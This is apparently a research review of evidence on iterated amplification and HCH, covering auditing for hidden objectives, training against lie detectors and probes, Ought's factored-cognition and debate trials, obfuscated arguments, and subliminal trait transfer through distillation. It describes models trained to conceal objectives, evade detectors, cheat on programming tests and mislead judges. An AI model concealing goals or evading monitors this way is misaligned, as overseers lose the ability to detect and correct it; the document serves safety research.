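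These replies are strongest against the more elaborate takeover stories and are less reassuring about HCH. Cohen and Hutter discuss extinction, but a model could avoid causing that and still mislead Hugh about his clinic. Yudkowsky's hidden phone signals are also harder to tell from human behaviour than an obvious takeover would be. No one has ever had the power to take over the world, so the training data cannot show what a person would do with it. M also imitates a person who has the help of an enormous imagined tree, and after many rounds that person may do things no human has done, so the fact that nobody has yet controlled humanity is weaker evidence about M.

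In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do. They prove an upper limit on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. The limit holds even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing, and the imitator needs to ask less and less often. This resembles Hubinger's suggestion that M should stand in for Hugh more often when it is confident. But in amplification the demonstrator is Hugh with M's help, so a guarantee of this kind is only as good as that help.

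Imitation may give much less protection once designers add reinforcement learning. One of Hubinger's fallbacks was to let reinforcement learning improve M as long as its answers stayed within a fixed distance of HCH's. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied a common version of this that penalises a model for moving away from a trusted imitator. If the imitator gives an action probability p, the standard penalty for always taking that action is log₂(1/p) bits. When p is one in a thousand, the penalty is about 10 bits, whether the action is harmless or disastrous. An imitator that is unsure how Hugh would act in a strange situation will give some probability to many things he would never do. Cohen and colleagues concluded that staying close to such an imitator is not a reliable way to control an advanced reinforcement learner.

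### Can overseers find a hidden objective?

Hubinger's safeguards require an overseer who can find an objective that a model is hiding. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether people could do this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the study. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers, and not to reveal this. Other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to find it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and samples of the training data.

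*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The DeepMind paper adds that success depended heavily on access to the training data, and that the team without it failed. Hugh would have all of M's training data, but it might not help him, because it would consist of his own honest answers. If M picked up a goal of its own during training, the data might contain no trace of it.

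Four teams and one model are also a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models and an AI investigator. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have each one. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, one version received stronger training against confessing than the other. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

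| Help the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| A second model that wrote openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A second model that got the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

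The best tools worked without looking inside the network. Tools that did look inside helped with the easiest models, which had learned from descriptive documents and had weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger concealment training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary conversation. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

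The investigator often had good evidence but did not use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the test cases. An interpretability tool picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. With another model, which was hostile to AI regulation, the same kind of tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Hugh's inspection of M₂ would similarly depend on how he and M₁ interpreted the evidence, as well as on the tools.

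We can't infer from these success rates how often Hugh would catch a deceptive M. A more capable investigator would probably do better, and the researchers think deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. The investigator also knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Hugh would have to decide whether M had a hidden goal at all, and every false alarm would delay training.

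### Training a model against its own lie detector

Other experiments are relevant to relaxed adversarial training and to whether a model learns to be safe or to look safe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activity for a small share of these questions, then let the detector influence the labels on the rest. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2.

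If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than the reward for honesty when t is more than a third. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can earn 2 every time, so lying is still the best strategy.

What the models learned depended on the training method. When they learned from rewards for their own answers, some learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. Models trained this way became honest if the detector was accurate enough or the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong enough. When models learned from fixed pairs of answers, they lied less than 25% of the time with realistically accurate detectors. This is mildly good news for imitation, which also uses fixed examples and gives a model fewer chances to discover what the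 detector misses. But Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label data, and it read the activity of the original model, not the one being trained. Relaxed adversarial training would instead reward M directly for changes to its own internals that reassure the overseer.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closer to this. The researchers trained three models of up to 14 billion parameters against probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and kept updating the probes as the models changed. They then fitted new probes from scratch. These scored 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about as well as on the original models, and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of the bad behavior above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In these models, training against the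 probes had not hidden what they looked for, which is direct evidence against the worst version of Hubinger's worry about overfitting.

A new probe needs labelled examples, though, and the choice of examples matters a great deal. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers fitted probes to detect whether a statement was true. When the model was deceptive, probes fitted only on cooperative contexts scored near zero at the network's last layer, meaning they almost always ranked falsehoods above truths. Probes fitted on both kinds of context scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely in every trial of one type. This is probably because what is true and what the model is about to say are the same when the model is honest, so a probe may learn to detect either.

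Hugh would have plenty of examples of M answering honestly, and perhaps none in which he knew that M was deceiving him. He could train other models to deceive, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and fit his probes to those. He would then have to hope that M, if it ever became deceptive, would represent its lies in the same way as those models do.

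## Experiments with people who solve problems in pieces

Finding a hidden goal in M would matter little if a tree of people could not answer hard questions. Researchers can test whether it can on a small scale by arranging real people in a tree and limiting what each person sees or how long each works. Wentworth called for such tests in 2022. By then Ought had run several, and a team at OpenAI had tested debate with human debaters and judges.

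### Ten minutes of programming each

In the simplest trials, which Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought in late 2018, people worked on a problem in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each person worked for ten minutes, using a shared document of notes and a code editor, and then handed over to someone new.

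Ought (2018) reports that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, for a total of about 47 hours. They solved four of the problems. A player working alone would probably have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem, but there was no comparison group to confirm this. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work each.

Some players opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and one wrong line of code was still there at the end. Ten minutes was too short for a player to find it in code that other people had written. Players did better when someone had left them a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which they could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

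People usually needed several attempts to learn to prepare the next person's turn instead of making as much progress as they could. Some of them could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so it is hard to tell whether the relay caused the failures. A relay also differs from HCH because it is a single chain in which everyone can read the original problem and all the notes, whereas a node in HCH would usually know less.

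### Reading questions in ninety seconds

Ought also built actual trees of questions and sub-questions, using a web app called Mosaic. Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one node at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass part of the remaining time budget to a sub-question.

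One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but the trees needed at least one or two hours. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limits on how much text each person could read and write.

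To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people who know the whole text and directly answer the sub-questions that a tree could obviously handle. The other participants can then concentrate on the sub-questions that a tree might not be able to handle. But somebody has to decide in advance which parts are easy, and mistaking a hard part for an easy one would make the tree look more capable than it is.

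Tasks with exact rules were much easier to divide. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, evaluated two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by asking and answering sub-questions. The software saved his steps and could then evaluate every other expression without him. This fits Hubinger's proofs about trees that run a program, but nobody has a program for answering SAT reading questions.

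### Choosing between two experts

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and began asking them to judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Judging also suits models that imitate people imperfectly, because it provides a measure of which answers are better.

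In Ought's trials, a typical question was what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers, one honest and the other meant to deceive. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question produced two new competing answers for another judge to choose between under the same limits. More than 60 people took part, for a combined total of over 150 hours a week.

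After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The trees were still too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without reaching a decision at the root. Ought then let the experts agree to explore a single path and concede the rest.

Ought had expected participants to discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win. Many of the methods participants found worked only under these rules and with music reviews. Christiano and Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between them, and then following it. Ought thought this and several other strategies were promising, but that none was enough by itself. It concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies full-time. This suggests that Hugh would not quickly find good sub-questions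 on his own, but it leaves open what he could do with instructions that took years to develop.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's next trial removed the need to think of questions (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

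Judges never saw the full review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

For comparison, other judges saw the claim without any evidence or with quotations that supported it in a single step. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in total.

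| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Evidence seems to have helped, but there is little sign that dividing it helped. The last two rows differ by about five percentage points, and chance could easily move a score based on 49 claims by 13 points in either direction. The researchers also chose the pass marks after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances low. With two other settings they tried, the divided arguments scored only 59% and 55%, compared with the 51% that rejecting every claim would have scored.

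A procedure like this rejects many true claims because every step must pass. If judges pass each sound step 80% of the time, independently, they will pass all the steps of a sound four-step argument only 41% of the time. A more lenient pass mark would accept more sound arguments but also more unsound ones.

Some of the false acceptances show how cutting up a text can mislead a careful reader. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as descriptions of immature adults. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full review. The judges' difficulty was that

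P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The details that corrected the impression were spread throughout the review, so no short rebuttal could include them all. The radiologist who sees only small squares of a scan has the same problem, but here it arose with a text that one person could read in full in a few minutes.

Judges also missed gaps in the arguments. In one case, four subclaims showed that a film had a political message and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread after China banned it. None of them showed that the reviewer was glad about the political message, and the reviewer had instead praised the spread of the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so could not point out the gap. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations, which might prevent such mistakes.

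The experts wrote arguments for their own claims and were told to choose claims that suited two-step arguments. They worked for Ought and knew the purpose of the study. Some judges worked on several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them.

### Small trees as evidence about large ones

The case for HCH requires that a tree keep improving as it gets deeper, but none of Ought's trials tested this. The film arguments had at most two levels, and the deeper trees often never finished. Ought hoped that five levels would eventually do better than two, but the improvement from one level to two was too small to measure.

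The participants also differed from the people in HCH. Most had little practice and only minutes to work, whereas Hugh might have a day and instructions that designers had refined for years. Poor results under these conditions are therefore weak evidence against HCH. Good results would also have been weak evidence for it. Anyone can answer a question about a film review by reading the review, so success would not show that a tree of people could answer questions too hard for any of its members.

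*Epistemology of HCH* notes that Ought took HCH's alignment for granted in its trials. The judges in the 2019 trials expected to face a dishonest expert, which is different from trusting a copy of Hugh who has fallen for a corrupting argument.

### Debates about physics

Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that debate is closely related to amplification, which involves an implicit tree of questions like the one in HCH. A debate follows one path through such a tree, so it is a less laborious way to test whether people can check a large argument in pieces.

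*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates from late 2019 about questions in the book *Thinking Physics*. One question is whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

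The researchers began with online workers who read short written debates. They planned to compare these workers with people who had seen no argument, or only one side's explanation. But the workers rushed, so the researchers switched to more capable judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters often avoided questions or changed the meaning of a word. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not, and whether the tub overflows depends on the total. The honest debater found it hard to explain this change of meaning to the judge within a small character limit.

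Barnes and colleagues changed the rules so that each round focused on one disputed claim. They also let a debater cross-examine an earlier version of the opponent, from before the latest rounds. People can't be copied the way a model can, so in one version a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds answered instead. A debater who changed the meaning of "iceberg" was then likely to get caught. These changes seemed to help, but they did not stop debaters from making arguments too large for either side to check.

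### Wrong arguments whose mistake nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when almost every step is correct and both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge may not be able to tell the two situations apart.

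Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, although standard tests prove that it is not prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,024 ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false, because the number is the product of two large primes. A judge who could fully check 100 ranges at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding the false statement. An honest debater who always knew which statement to challenge could factor the number.

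Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that proving a number is not prime is much easier than finding its factors. But they also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest side chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). In logic, A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is wrong.

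The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using further uncertain statements B and C. This produces four steps, and the false one depends on facts that neither side knows:

| The facts | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

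If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, each step has a 75% chance of being right. After ten rounds of division, there are 1,024 steps, each about 99.9% likely to be right, even though the conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments looked similar, because they were also long and a few errors could ruin them. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 nodes each with less than half written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a small step, and the researchers considered this unreasonable.

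They published examples of these arguments but no success rate, and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The examples are good evidence that the problem occurs outside cryptography, but they do not show how often it would occur or whether better-prepared experts could overcome it.

Debate worked better in a later trial with people. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment for which the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. It reports that judges who had not read a story did significantly better after a debate about it than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer with no opponent. The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after a debate. The experiment tested only one kind of task, and doing better than a single adviser is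 a much lower standard than the reliability Barnes wanted.

### How the same problem reaches HCH

Hugh could create an obfuscated argument by accident, without a dishonest debater. Suppose he wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks M about each of the 1,024 ranges. M can't search a whole range, so it answers each time that there is probably no factor there. That answer is right for 1,023 of the ranges, but if Hugh trusts all the answers, he wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

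M could instead give probabilities, about 99.9% for each range. If Hugh treated the replies as independent, he would multiply them and get 37%. He would get the same figure for a sound argument with 1,024 steps if M was equally unsure about each one. According to a reply to a reader under *Debate update*, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a division that includes questions the model can't answer. People can't always distinguish it from a good division without unpacking the entire tree.

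The ideal HCH avoids this problem because its unlimited copies of Hugh would search every range, but training replaces those copies with a model that has limited computation. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate or amplification could verify any answer with an argument people could follow, even if the argument was far too long to write out. They came to think that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

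Debate reaches PSPACE or NEXP only if the debaters have unlimited computation. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano also expect that people can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof of manageable length that a checker can verify, possibly using random choices.

### Replacing accusations with probabilities

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a human can judge.

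The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 99%. In a simplified version of the scoring, the prover can bet that a step's probability is too low, gaining 0.01 if the step is true and losing 0.99 if it is false. The expected gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

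The prover can gain only by knowing more than the estimator about where the false step is. The dishonest debater's ignorance of this made the obfuscated argument hard to attack, but it is now a disadvantage.

The same rule can hurt honest provers. If all 100 steps are true, an estimator can still give each one 99%, and the prover gains only 0.01 by correcting a step. If the steps are independent, those probabilities imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument is right. The protocol therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion stays about as likely when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. For instance, if any one of three independent lines of evidence would establish a conclusion, lowering each from certainty to 99% leaves the conclusion 99.9999% likely.

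Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that when arguments are stable, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as the opponent. The proof assumes that human judgments on the smallest questions are correct and that the debaters play well, so training would still have to produce such debaters. Using the idea in HCH would require M to report well-calibrated probabilities and Hugh to divide questions in ways that tolerate small errors. Adding 1,024 numbers tolerates errors poorly, because one wrong sum changes the total. It is not known how many difficult scientific or moral questions have arguments that would tolerate errors better.

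## Experiments with models that divide questions

Many of Ought's trees were never finished because a person had to fill every node. A model can fill thousands of nodes in minutes, so researchers can train models on divided questions, build much larger trees and measure how often the answers are right.

### A first test of the training loop

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop in 2018 on five small tasks from computer science. In each task, M receives a set of facts too large for the questioner to see, such as a map of 64 points and 128 one-way roads, and learns to answer questions about it. The questioner can look up single facts, which the software always returns correctly, but has to ask M for everything else.

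A hand-written program played Hugh's role, and no person took part. The program divided every question by a simple, fixed rule that the researchers knew before they started.

| Task | Typical question | How the program divides it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is item x after 13 identical shuffles? | Asks where x is after 6, asks where the item found there goes after 6 more, looks up one last shuffle | 7,000 |
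| Chain of definitions | What is x, if x = f(y, z)? | Asks for y and z, looks up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sum | What do the values of f add up to over all strings of the form 0∗∗1∗∗? | Puts 0 in the first gap and asks, puts 1 there and asks, adds the replies | 10,000 |
| Labelled groups | Which label belongs to x's group? | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, asks for that point's label | 20,000 |
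| Shortest path | How many roads lie between x and y? | Asks for the first stop on the way, asks how far y is from there, adds 1 | 24,000 |

The researchers needed so few calls because the helper model H′ learned to take over dividing the questions. M's target kept changing as M improved.

With the shuffles, for example, H′ needs no help with two or three, because it can look up each one. For four to seven shuffles it needs M's answers about two or three, and this pattern continues through five levels, up to 63 shuffles. At every level M was less accurate than Amp(M), which it was imitating. Amp(M) was slightly less accurate than M had been one level down, because it needed several correct replies. If M is right 95% of the time and Amp(M) needs two correct replies, Amp(M) is right only about 90% of the time.

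Two measures kept training stable. H′ consulted a copy of M that used a running average of M's recent parameters, so the training targets changed more slowly. The problems also started with 8 items and grew towards 64, with the size increasing only when M matched at least 85% of its current targets.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the correct answers with ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification, which trained M on its own divided answers, solved all five tasks without any correct answers to the full questions. It used about twice as much computation per question but needed at worst modestly more training steps, which is a good result for the loop.

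The shortest-path task also includes a question that leads back to itself. To find the first stop between x and y, the program queries M with that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying M again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps the one that is closer according to M. Christiano had warned that such questions can have several consistent answers. Here the look-ups probably ruled out the bad ones, because every distance must be one more than the next distance along the path, and the path must end with a real road to y.

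The experiment gives little evidence about whether HCH could solve harder problems, as Christiano and colleagues made clear. It didn't test whether people can divide interesting tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people divide them. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every sub-question had a reasonable chance of appearing as a question on its own, which is much easier to arrange for shuffles than for open-ended problems.

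### Summaries of whole novels

OpenAI's next large experiment brought people back into the process. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about a dozen summaries, and kept combining summaries this way until only one remained.

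The people who trained the model only had to read the text that went into one step. Wu and colleagues estimated that each example would have cost over 50 times as much if someone had needed to read the whole book.

The model first learned by imitation, predicting summaries that people had written. People then chose the better of two summaries by the model, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to score well on the reward model. A penalty kept the summariser from moving too far from the earlier model, usually the best one trained by imitation. The finished system was therefore closer to approval-based amplification than to imitative amplification.

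After the early stages, collecting comparisons was a more efficient use of people's time than collecting more written summaries. On single passages, a model with 6 billion parameters did about as well with 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons as with 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. People also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. This counts against Hubinger's hope that imitation could be equally efficient, although Wu and colleagues used the standard imitation loss rather than the more sophisticated measure of closeness he had in mind.

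For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average it did much worse than people. The largest model trained with preferences did much better than the one trained only by imitation, though it had learned from more data. The imitation model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir includes, in the middle of an account of his political career, the statement that a woman called Laura has breast cancer.

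Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. Some mistakes came from dividing the text. In one chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only the passage with the request, without the context that makes its meaning clear, and reported a marriage proposal. The judges of Ought's film reviews made the same kind of mistake when they read quotations without the full review. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters, because each detail may be too minor to include in the first summary.

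More training at the higher levels did not fix these problems. Models trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on combining them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree. The last and largest whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. This may be because the higher nodes take the model's own summaries as input, so their input changes whenever the model does. Such changes caused little trouble with shuffles, but they may be a serious obstacle for messier tasks, and HCH would have many more levels.

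Wu and colleagues also left out the last step of amplification, which is to train a single model to summarise a book directly. Their system therefore still had to build the whole tree for every book.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Each round of the training loop distils one model's answers into the next model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can pass on traits unrelated to the answers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on the remaining replies, without seeing the instruction, may then name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues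 saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later research traced most of the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare points at which teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Hiding these points from the student removes most of the effect, but a reader looking at the lists would see nothing unusual at these points.

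Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by the fact that teacher and student start from the same parameters, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simplified version of the argument fits in a few lines. Let v be the small change in parameters that made the teacher love cats. On number prompts, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jv, where J measures how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by ηJᵀJv. The overlap between this movement and v is

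v · (ηJᵀJv) = η|Jv|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even though no prompt mentions cats. If the student had started from different parameters, its J would be different and the argument would not hold.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters, mostly using small models with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did, and measured how much its preference had grown in those cases.

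| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but it is far weaker without one. In another test, the researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. With three small models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, so filtering out suspicious patterns within the lists would not have been enough to prevent the effect.

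Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears when training adjusts all the parameters, and depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that uses less computation by training a small add-on to the network. They also found that the effect depended on context. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, one student model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, compared with 8.9% before training. Without that instruction, the figure was about 13%.

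However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they adjusted all the parameters of a small model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports that low-rank adaptation is unnecessary. Feng, Springer and colleagues may partly reconcile these results in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They found that the effect is usually absent when all parameters are free to change, but that penalties restricting the change can make it strong. More training data also strengthened it. This is a problem for designers, who might add such a penalty to stop a model from picking up unwanted habits.

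Repeated distillation of M is close to the worst case, because each new model normally starts from the same parameters as the one it learns from. If M₁ had a hidden preference, M₂ could acquire it from answers Hugh had read and approved. Hugh gives some protection when he writes the answers himself, because M₁'s traits can then reach M₂ only through what he takes from M₁'s replies. But he loses much of this protection when H′ or M writes the training answers to save him time.

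### Whether traits grow over many rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait that passes from one model to the next gets stronger with each further round of training. They gave a model one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery and contempt for humanity, then trained a second model on its outputs, a third on the second's outputs, and so on. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

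With imitation, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Only 12 of the 270 trials in which the models learned from each other's documents showed amplification, and it was fragile. One model that started with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more and more superstitious, but with 26 examples the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round. Models with amplified traits also tended to write badly, and one eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis. With enough data, a trait could last for at least 20 rounds without growing.

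Preference training was more dangerous. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained models to prefer their own latest answers to those of the original model. Traits grew reliably, and in some runs became extreme, when each round continued from the previous model's parameters. The growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original model.

These results mildly favour imitation over approval, and they suggest restarting M from its original parameters in every round. They are less reassuring about traits that are harmful from the start, which can apparently survive many rounds of imitation unchanged. The experiments also leave out the step in which someone consults several copies of the model and combines their answers, which is meant to make the system more capable but might strengthen a trait too.

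### Models that send text to other models

Since 2025, many developers have built systems in which language models divide a task and call other models, without any training on the result. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents one for texts too long for a single model. The software stores the text outside the model and gives the root model only the text's length, its opening and a way to access it. The root model then writes code that reads parts of the text, cuts it into pieces, sends the pieces to other model calls and stores the replies. This resembles strong HCH because a node can pass on a pointer to material it has not read.

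The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. They tried four kinds of task:

- questions about a collection of computer code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens);
- questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens);
- questions that require classifying nearly every entry in a long list (131,000 tokens);
- questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list (32,000 tokens).

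The table shows the scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

| System | Code | Documents | Entries | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Stored text, no calls to other models | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
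| Two levels | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from storing the text where code could search it. GPT-5 alone could not fit all of those texts into its input. OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant, scored 64 and 94 on these tasks when it kept the text in a file. Dividing the work mattered more for the lists, where the model has to understand every entry and can't find the answer by searching for keywords.

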